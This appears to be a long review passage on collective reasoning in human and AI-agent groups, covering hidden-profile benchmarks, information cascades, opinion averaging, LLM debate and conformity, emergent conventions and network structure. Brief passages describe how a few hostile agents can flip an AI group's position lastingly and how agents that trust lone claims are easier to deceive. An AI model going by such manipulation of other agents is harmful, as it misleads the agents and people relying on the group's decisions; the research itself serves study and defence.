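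People who have never met can get some of this benefit from assigned roles. In another murder mystery, Stasser and two colleagues gave each member extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues and gave more correct answers when everyone was told who was the expert on which suspect, but not when each expert was told in private. This fits the causes above, because a public role gives its holder a reason to speak and the others a reason to believe what the holder says.

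Another remedy is devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the option the group is starting to favour. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used it made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

### Hidden profiles for AI agents

AI agents with separate contexts can easily end up in the same position as Ana, Ben and Cat. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if single agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share.

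In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate after heavy rain. Everyone knows that West City and East Town have prepared for evacuees. One leader knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both places, so the right answer is North Hill. This is harder than choosing between Reed and Shaw, because each fact seems unimportant until someone combines it with another.

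Li and colleagues tested 15 models from four families, usually in groups of four instances. After discussion, 30.1% of the agents chose the right option, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone with full information.

On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested 24 groups of people, who chatted for 15 minutes.

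| | With their own facts, before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people made up about half the difference between their performance with partial and full information by talking, and the agents made up about a third. Part of the agents' difficulty may have come from their prompt, which told them to keep each message to one or two sentences and did not mention that others might have different facts. When Li and colleagues added that information, GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks rose to 37%, and when they told the agents to share everything, it rose to 47%. Longer discussions helped only up to a point, and results were worse with 20 rounds than with 15.

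Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven. The comparison is rough because groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, but the sampling formula predicts some decline as groups grow.

Li and colleagues changed the rules of discussion on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents were failing to mention facts or failing to draw conclusions from them.

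| Rules of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises what has been said | 24% | 71% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 93% | 98% |

The agents reasoned well once they had all the facts, so their main problem was failing to share them. People seem to have more trouble than the agents with the reasoning itself, since 40% of them chose wrongly even with all the information. Full disclosure is easier in HiddenBench than in most work because each agent has only a handful of facts. An agent that has read a thousand pages cannot repeat everything and must guess what its colleagues need.

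The third row shows a more practical method. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts. The improvement is large, but scores in free discussion vary a good deal with the choice of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the whole benchmark and 17% on these 18 tasks.

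The effect of dissent depended on the model. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23% to 49%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, accuracy on the same tasks fell from 89% to 31%.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar test of its own, newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in tasks such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 trials per model. In groups running Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

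Li and colleagues had found that neither a model's size nor its ability when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do. Anthropic, which compared only its own models, found that groups of more capable models did better. Mythos 5's score shows that a strong model can overcome most of the problem without special rules, but even its groups did somewhat worse when the facts were divided among members.

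Anthropic points out that making agents more willing to believe a claim made by only one agent has a drawback. If only one agent knows a fact, no other agent can check it. Agents that readily accept such claims will solve more hidden profiles, but they will also be easier to deceive.

### When private evidence conflicts

In a hidden profile, pooling all the facts identifies the right answer. Outside the laboratory, private evidence may conflict, and Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this case in *Flag Game*. They hid a country's flag and showed each agent a small piece of it. In randomly drawn pairs, one agent then told the other its guess.

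In groups of GPT-4o agents, the share that ended up with the right country rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. Small groups that failed often agreed on a wrong country, while large ones tended to split. In one run with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agents all settled on France, and 64 agents split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical bands.

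The explanation uses the same formula as the sampling model. Suppose that 20% of the pieces clearly show the true country and 5% seem to show a particular wrong country. The table gives the probability that at least one agent holds each kind of piece.

| Number of agents | Someone has clear evidence for the true country | Someone has apparent evidence for the rival |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
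| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 96% |

A group of four often has no clear evidence, and its members may agree on a mistake by copying one another. A large group almost always has both clear and apparently clear evidence. Agents with either kind keep repeating their view, and undecided agents copy whichever side they hear. In Pavlova and Tanaka's model, this alone would not reduce average accuracy, so they reproduce the decline by also assuming that undecided agents accept one country's name more readily than the other's. They consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a falsehood, because some members of a divided group still hold the right answer and could correct the rest.

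Mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone when all the agents could see one another's reports. Working alone, the two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece of the flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag could not contain that piece. But GPT-5.4 did better as a manager that saw none of the flag and had to judge from the others' reports, answering correctly 57% of the time compared with about 48% for GPT-4o.

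Telling agents to pay attention to other agents also raised the share of correct final answers from 54% to 81% when all the reports were public. But pushing them too hard to do so lowered accuracy when they talked in pairs.

### Controlling what agents tell each other

An operator can also require agents to share all their information instead of letting them choose what to share. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) used a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each of which ruled out some answers. Worker agents copied out their cards, software checked the copies against the originals and put them in a common table, and a final agent answered from the table. The answer was right 26% of the time when three workers held two cards each, 96% of the time when the three workers held four cards each, and every time when four workers covered all 16 cards.

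Used this way, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58 percentage points higher than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did without the table. Han's explanation is that even a strong reasoner cannot use a clue it never receives. However, this puzzle suits the method unusually well, because the designer knew in advance that the cards contained everything needed and could specify exactly how to record them.

When nobody knows beforehand which facts matter, a controller can direct the conversation as it unfolds. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which every agent reports after each message how probable it considers each option. The controller uses these probabilities, and whether recent messages have added anything new, to decide whether the next speaker should challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or provide a new fact. It chooses the agent that disagrees most with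 the group for a challenge or an explanation, and the agent that has spoken least for a new fact, on the guess that these agents are likely to hold something the others lack.

In tests with 12 models on tasks like those in HiddenBench, this method was more accurate than taking turns, and sometimes more accurate than giving every agent all the facts. Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee that limits how far each move can fall short of the best available one, as scored by a formula that rewards confidence, agreement and new evidence. However, a group can score well on that formula and still be wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to try out the possible next moves before comparing them.

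### An AI facilitator for human groups

A language model can guide a human discussion in much the same way. Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online, put them in groups of three, and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. All three members knew four of each candidate's ten attributes, and each member knew two more that the others didn't. Participants knew that the right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, and they could consult their own information sheets throughout. Each member's sheet favoured a different candidate, so one member began with reason to prefer the right one. This made the task easier than a hidden profile in which everyone starts out favouring a wrong candidate.

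The facilitator, GPT-5, followed the chat without seeing the candidates' ratings or knowing the answer. After new messages, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for helpfulness: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote the message for that intervention. In some groups everyone saw these messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

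| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Groups in which all three members chose correctly | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts mentioned about the right candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Two thirds of the unaided groups failed even though their members had the information in front of them, so forgetting cannot explain the failures. Both kinds of facilitation helped, but better pooling of facts may be only part of the reason. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter in groups where the majority was already right. This would help to explain why private facilitators raised accuracy as much as a shared one did, even though they did not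 clearly increase the number of private facts mentioned.

Córdova and colleagues tested the three interventions only as a package, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some of those with private ones disliked that each member got different messages. The groups consisted of strangers who met once in a text chat, and the experiment did not compare the model with a trained human facilitator.

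## How seeing others' opinions changes a group's accuracy

People often learn what others have concluded without learning why. For example, a diner sees that one restaurant is full and the next is empty, or a journal's referee hears that another journal has rejected the paper. Other people's conclusions are useful because they usually rest on some evidence. But anyone who copies a conclusion makes it look better supported without adding any evidence, so mistakes can spread.

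### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices, so the group loses their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how a cascade begins. People choose in turn between two options, X and Y, which are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private clue, called a signal, and sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals. Suppose each signal is right two times in three, independently of the others, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

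Ana goes first. Her signal favours X, so she chooses X, and Ben can infer what her signal was. If his signal also favours X, he chooses X too. If it favours Y, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ben chooses X, but Cat's signal favours Y. Cat can compare how probable the two earlier choices and her own signal would be if X were right and if Y were right.

| | If X is right | If Y is right |
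| :- | :- | :- |
| Ana's signal favours X | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben then chooses X (by signal or by coin) | 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| Cat's signal favours Y | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All three together | 5/27 | 4/27 |

The odds are 5 to 4 in favour of X, so Cat should choose X against her own signal. Since she would have chosen X with either signal, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. That person faces the same odds as Cat did and also chooses X, as does everyone after that.

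If Ana and Ben choose differently, their signals cancel out and Cat is in the same position as the first person. The first two people both choose the right option with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, both choose the wrong one with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and differ with probability 2/9. When they differ, the process starts again with the next pair, so the probability of ending in a wrong cascade is 2/9 divided by 7/9, which is 2/7, or about 29%.

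When people guess in turn, each seeing a private signal and the earlier guesses, the last person is right only about 71% of the time, no matter how many people guess, compared with 67% for someone who relies only on their own signal. If 101 people voted according to their signals, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Letting people see earlier signals would also help, because later signals could outweigh misleading early ones.

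Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. After two people choose X, the odds that X is right are only 5 to 2. A newcomer whose signal is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) would choose Y if that signal favoured Y. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions and social norms can change suddenly. The share of wrong cascades also depends on how people break ties. If Ben always followed his own signal instead of tossing a coin, his choice would reveal that signal, and the share would fall from 29% to 20%.

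Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and a second urn held one "a" and two "b" balls. After a die roll selected an urn, each student privately drew a ball, put it back and publicly guessed which urn it came from, earning money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses leaned far enough one way to start one.

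In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) questioned whether people in cascade experiments work out the odds. In their experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better than rational calculation did. People who follow their own signals may be wrong more often, but their choices still carry information that helps those who choose later.

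### Repeated averaging

In many groups, people hear one another's opinions repeatedly and adjust their own a little each time. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of this in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the previous estimates from the people they listen to, possibly including themselves, and the weights stay the same from round to round.

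*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) gives an example with three people, in which Ana gives equal weight to Ben's and Cat's last estimates, Ben copies Ana's, and Cat copies Ben's. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat start with estimates of 100, 150 and 200.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cat |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Start | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 175 | 100 | 150 |
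| 2 | 125 | 175 | 100 |
| 3 | 137.5 | 125 | 175 |
| 6 | 143.75 | 131.25 | 150 |
| Eventually | 140 | 140 | 140 |

They settle on 140 rather than the plain average of 150 because their influence is unequal. A person's influence depends on who listens to them, how closely, and how influential those listeners are. Only Ben listens to Ana, and he gives her his full attention, so she has as much influence as he does. Only Ana listens to Cat, and she gives Cat half her attention, so Cat has half as much influence as Ana. Their shares of the total influence are therefore 2/5 for Ana, 2/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Cat, and the weighted average is 2/5 × 100 + 2/5 × 150 + 1/5 × 200 = 140.

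People in this model naively treat each round's opinions as new evidence, even when they are hearing their own earlier views repeated by someone else.

Golub and Jackson proved that a large group whose members see each other's opinions can still reach the truth, provided that nobody keeps too much influence. They assume that the errors in the starting estimates are independent and average zero. As the group grows, its final estimate then approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero, because otherwise that member's error never averages out.

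Suppose a leader gives equal weight to everyone's opinion, including her own, and each follower splits their weight equally between the leader's opinion and their own. The leader then has at least a third of the total influence, however many followers there are. Her error alone adds at least (1/3)² = 1/9 of the variance of a single judgement to the variance of the group's judgement, so the group is never more accurate than the average of nine independent judgements. Equal influence would not correct a mistake that most members share at the start.

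In this model, Golub and Jackson found no connection between how fast a group comes to agree and whether it agrees on the truth.

### When social influence helps a crowd

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how seeing other people's estimates affected 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 estimated quantities such as Switzerland's population density and the number of murders there in 2006, answering each question five times. Between answers, they saw everyone's estimates, only the average, or nothing. Payment depended on accuracy, so the students gained nothing by conforming for its own sake.

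When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the groups' combined estimates did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to fall nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range a worse guide for an outsider.

The typical student probably got closer to the truth. Page's diversity prediction theorem implies that if the spread of the estimates shrinks while the error of their average stays the same, the average individual error must also shrink. But the group as a whole gained little, and an outsider could no longer see how much its members had disagreed.

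In a 2017 study, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put people in online groups of 40, showed each person the average estimate of the members they were connected to, and let them revise their own. In decentralised groups, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's estimate became more accurate even as individual estimates converged. In centralised groups, where everyone was connected to one central person, the group's estimate tended to move towards that person's, whether or not it was accurate.

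Centralisation cannot explain why the two experiments differ, because every member of the Zurich groups was equally visible. Who changes their mind matters more. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. In DeGroot's terms, these people gave their own estimates more weight, which increased their influence on the final result.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat guess 105, 130 and 140 when the truth is 100. Each then revises their guess to a weighted average, with half the weight on their own guess and a quarter on each of the others. One person may instead keep 80% of the weight on their own guess and put 10% on each of the others.

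| Who holds firm | Final estimate | Error |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nobody | 125 | 25 |
| Ana, who guessed 105 | 118.3 | 18.3 |
| Cat, who guessed 140 | 130 | 30 |

When everybody is equally stubborn, the group converges on its original average and becomes no more accurate. Social influence makes the average more accurate if the members who know more are more stubborn, and less accurate if the most stubborn members are the most mistaken.

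The Zurich experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, since it had only 24 group-question pairs per condition. A few enormous guesses also distorted the feedback, raising the average first estimate of Switzerland's population density to 2,644, although the true figure was 184 and the median guess was 130. Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large guesses and was initially too low on all six questions. An inflated average would therefore have pushed students in the right direction. The groups' error did fall slightly, especially when students saw only the average, but this kind of improvement would not carry over to questions on which people guess too high.

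### Debate between AI agents

Early results from debate, in which agents revise their answers after reading one another's, were encouraging. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate school mathematics problems for two rounds. Debate reached 85% accuracy, compared with 77% for a single copy, although a simple vote among separate copies reached 81%.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that voting accounts for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to debate. They explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent moves towards whatever answers it reads, right or wrong, in proportion to how common they are. Some agents correct their mistakes and others pick up new ones, so the expected share of belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next. In their model, debate helps only if something favours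 correct answers, such as a way to check answers or a tendency to keep correct ones.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate sometimes made groups of models less accurate, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Agents often gave up a correct answer after reading a peer's flawed reasoning, and tended to agree with that reasoning rather than challenge it. Becker and colleagues observed the opposite in people, who revised their estimates less when those estimates were more accurate. An operator can limit this problem by recording the agents' first answers and checking whether a vote based on those answers would have been more accurate than the debate.

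### How strongly AI agents follow a majority

To study conformity separately from reasoning, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents two options with no reason to prefer either. Each agent began with one of the two at random. The program then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. For nearly all of the ten models, one formula approximated the probability of choosing the first option:

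P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here *m* is the first option's lead (its share of the group minus the other option's share), and tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The "majority force" β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 3 chooses the more popular option 77% of the time, and an agent with a β of 0.5 does so 55% of the time. In this example, the majority grows only if agents choose the more popular option more than 60% of the time. When the lead is small, growth requires a β above 1.

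Complete agreement requires a higher β. Even in a unanimous group, each agent switches sides with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

For most models, β fell as groups became larger, which limited how large a group could be and still agree. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000, the largest they tested it in. All these models are now old, but the more capable ones generally had higher limits.

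The cause of the limit is not settled. De Marzo and colleagues found that longer lists of opinions made little difference when they simply asked the models to count. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports a later test in which agents recognised a clear majority in groups of every size but had more trouble recognising a narrow one as the list grew. Both findings could be right if agents count carefully only when asked to.

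The comparison with human groups attracted attention in *Science Advances*, which published the study in 2026, and in news coverage, because some models agreed in groups larger than the roughly 150 to 300 people often given as the limit for informal human groups. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices. Because the task had no right answer, the experiment also could not show whether agents would resist a wrong majority.

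### Groups that settle against their own leanings

On most real questions, a model already leans towards one side. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions and added this leaning, *h*, to the formula:

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

A positive *h* favours the first position, and a negative *h* favours the second. If conformity is strong and the leaning is weak, a group that starts on the side its members would not otherwise choose can stay there. For example, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided settled on classifying people by gender self-identification rather than biological sex. When about 90% of the agents started on the side of biological sex, virtually every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil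 fuels, the model's leaning was strong enough that groups settled on renewables from every starting point.

More than 60% of the pairs could produce such a trap for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", but their experiment measures only whether a group goes against its usual leaning, which may be right or wrong.

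De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed positions to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after those agents left. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents could cause a lasting switch like this, though in this example the added agents made up 41% of the enlarged group.

### Conventions and bias that emerge in a group

Agents can reach a common choice even if none of them sees the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents in a pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the group settled on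 a single letter within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in the first round. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, but from the third round on they treated the letters differently. After one pair of mismatches between M and Q, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in those mismatches were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

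The agents therefore had a bias, but it appeared only once they had some history to respond to, so testing a new agent by itself would miss it. The group then reinforced the bias, because each success with the favoured letter made the next one more likely.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this to pairs of words and much larger groups. To make this feasible, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated the agents using those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an individual preference, or create a new one. For instance, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

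Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so results from a few dozen agents may not apply to a much larger group.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that the models may simply recognise a well-known coordination game from their training data, and that agents which keep using a successful word are bound to agree. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that different pairs could settle on different words, which would prevent the group from agreeing. When they asked the models, every one answered that it was playing with a single partner. Knowing the game would not determine which of two equivalent words an agent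 chooses. Training may still explain much of the bias, since it presumably shaped how the models respond to particular words and histories.

A convention can also change after the group has settled on it. When Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used an alternative word, the whole group switched once there were enough of them. Overturning a word that the group favoured took more of these agents than overturning one it did not. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about a quarter of the group.

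AI agents can influence people's conventions too. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a game in which people and agents developed shared descriptions. When one member in eight was an agent, agreement was 8% stronger than in groups of people alone, and the agents mostly adapted to the people's wording. With intermediate shares of agents, neither side fully adapted and agreement was weaker. When three quarters of the members were agents, agreement was strong again, but the people adopted the agents' wording.

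### Detecting a source that lies

In DeGroot's model, the weight each person gives a source is fixed, so people never stop trusting a bad one. A more careful listener would give a source less weight after catching it in a mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models do this. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts because it could not observe the world itself. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

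Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies, one that averaged all the scouts' reports and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to matching a listener that knew who was lying. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

The test gives agents a fair chance to detect the liar because other scouts can expose it, whereas no one else can check the private facts in a hidden profile. Anthropic therefore argues that agents should adjust their trust to the circumstances, as courts do when they discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. People also have reputations to lose and colleagues who remember past lies, but agents that start each task without a record of earlier dealings have neither unless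 their operators provide such a record.

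## How the pattern of connections affects what a group finds

If members of a group share every discovery immediately, the group may settle on the first good one and stop looking. Members who rarely talk may find something better but take longer to spread it. Which approach works better depends on the problem, how members copy one another, and how much time they have.

### Describing a network

A network consists of nodes, which here are people or AI agents, and ties, which connect nodes that exchange information. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat all talk to one another, and so do Dan, Eve and Fay. The only tie between the two trios connects Cat and Dan.

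Density is the share of possible ties that exist. A group of six people has 15 pairs, so if seven of those pairs talk to each other, the density is 7/15, or 47%.

The path length between two people is the fewest ties a message must cross to get from one to the other. It is 1 for Ana and Ben, and 3 for Ana and Eve, because the message goes through Cat and Dan. The average over all 15 pairs is 1.8. Researchers call a network with a short average path length "efficient", which means only that information can travel through it quickly.

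Clustering measures how often two people with a contact in common also talk to each other. Ana's two contacts talk to each other, so her score is 1. Cat has three contacts, and only one of the three pairs they form (Ana and Ben) talks, so her score is 1/3. The average for the group is 0.78.

A single extra tie can shorten many paths. If Ana and Eve start talking, the average path length falls from 1.8 to 1.53. Hemmatian and colleagues describe a small-world network as one with tight local clusters and a few long-range ties like this one, so messages travel quickly even though most people talk only to their neighbours.

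### Weak ties and structural holes

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that new information tends to reach people through acquaintances. Two close friends of the same person usually get to know each other. If Cat were close to both Ana and Dan, Ana and Dan would probably have met, and Cat would no longer be the only link between the trios. The only tie between two groups is therefore usually a weak one. Close friends also tend to know the same things, so they have less news for one another.

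Granovetter surveyed professional and technical workers in a Boston suburb who had found jobs through a contact. Only 17% said they had been seeing that person at least twice a week, while 28% said once a year or less. Most people have far more acquaintances than friends, so this does not prove that any one acquaintance is more useful than any one friend. Better evidence came in 2022, when Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues analysed experiments in which LinkedIn had varied which new contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people. Moderately weak ties, as measured by the number of mutual contacts, led to more job changes than either strong ties or the weakest ones.

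Sytch, Tatarynowicz and Gulati write in *Incentives and Opportunities for Bridging Across Network Communities* that researchers say ties between communities spread fads and diseases as well as innovations.

Another sociologist, Ronald Burt, thought that the gap between groups, which he called a structural hole, mattered more than the weakness of the tie across it. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) summarises his reasoning that people in the same part of a network mostly repeat the same information, so contacts across a hole are more likely to have something new.

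Burt also emphasised control. Cat and Dan hear the other trio's news before their friends do, and can delay it, change it or keep it to themselves. They lose this power as soon as Ana and Eve start talking. The person who spans a hole may therefore benefit from keeping it open, even if the group would gain from closing it. In a 2004 study of several hundred managers at an American electronics company, Burt found that those whose contacts spanned holes were better paid and proposed ideas that senior executives rated more highly. This may be partly because capable managers attract a wider range of contacts.

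### Spreading one solution or keeping several searches going

Suppose Ana finds a solution worth 60 points that no small change can improve. Eve is working on a different approach, which is worth 20 so far but gains 10 points a round and could reach 100. If news of Ana's solution reaches Eve after one round, Eve's approach is worth 30, so she drops it and copies Ana. If the news takes five rounds, Eve's approach is worth 70, so she continues with it, and her solution eventually spreads to Ana. On an easy problem, where every improvement leads towards the same best answer, the delay would only slow the group down.

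David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied this tension in a 2007 simulation. Each of 100 agents had a solution made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on five of the others. If any of an agent's contacts had a better solution, the agent copied the best one it saw. Otherwise it tried changing one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped. Fully connected groups improved fastest, but their agents soon all had the same mediocre solution. Groups arranged in a line improved slowly but ended up with better solutions.

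Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in 2012 and found the opposite. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for oil on a map for 15 rounds, and each person saw the choices and earnings of three others. The eight networks they tested differed in path length. Groups in the efficient networks, which had shorter paths, earned more, even though Mason and Watts had given the maps features thought to favour slow networks.

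He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of these games and found that the average score fell by 4.65 points for each extra step of average path length. The evidence is strong if each game counts as a separate observation (p = 0.01) but weaker if the games are averaged within each of the eight networks (p = 0.08).

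The two studies differ in how agents copy. Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied the best solution they saw, immediately and in full. People copied only partly and imprecisely, so they kept exploring even when information spread quickly. By He and colleagues' measure, only 54% of people's choices were close to a contact's previous one. The studies also measure success differently. Mason and Watts counted earnings over just 15 rounds, which favours finding a good solution early, and Lazer and Friedman's efficient networks were also ahead at first.

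Later simulations support the explanation based on copying. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that groups do better in slow networks when people copy their most successful contact, the rule Lazer and Friedman had assumed, but better in efficient networks when people copy the most common solution among their contacts. This is probably because, under the second rule, a new solution has to gain some support before it can spread. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that groups do best when either the network or the copying rule favours speed and the other favours variety.

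*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds that people can also use a tie to work on a problem together. In its model, groups that mostly copied often did worse than people working alone, and they did better in slow networks than in efficient ones. Groups that mostly collaborated did better in efficient networks because more ties gave people more partners with different skills.

Some experiments with people also conflict with Mason and Watts's findings. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Networks of local cliques did better on problems that required a broad search, while networks with more long-range ties did better on problems that required a narrower search. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports a data science competition in which slow networks beat efficient ones in every trial, on both their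 best solution and their members' average.

### Combining separate discoveries

The best solution to a problem may combine several others, so a group may need to develop them all. In a 2016 experiment, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six develop chemical compounds in a computer game. Players could make the most advanced compounds only by combining the products of separate lines of work. According to the review *Collective minds*, some groups worked together throughout, while others worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice. The groups that worked in pairs got further. When everyone can see the most successful line of work, they tend to join it, and nobody develops the other line the group will need later.

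Too little contact also prevents this kind of progress, because no one combines the separate discoveries. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* cites models in which an intermediate number of ties works best. It suggests that something similar may happen among hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps and visit one another. The BaYaka of Central Africa use 32 of the medicinal plants covered in one study, but no individual knew all of them.

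### Zollman's argument for less communication

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that communication can also make a community stop collecting evidence too soon. He modelled research as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must play a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") to learn how well it pays.

In Zollman's 2007 model, researchers choose in each round between two treatments. They know that the old one works 50% of the time. The new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and everyone starts with a random degree of confidence that it is better. Those who are more than 50% confident try it on 1,000 patients. The others use the old treatment, which tells them nothing about the new one. Everyone then applies Bayes' rule to their own results and those of their contacts. If a trial has *s* successes and *f* failures, the rule gives:

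new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(s − f)

Even if the new treatment is better, a trial will by chance produce 490 or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. A result of exactly 490 multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.92, which lowers a researcher's confidence from 51% to 49%, and she stops testing it.

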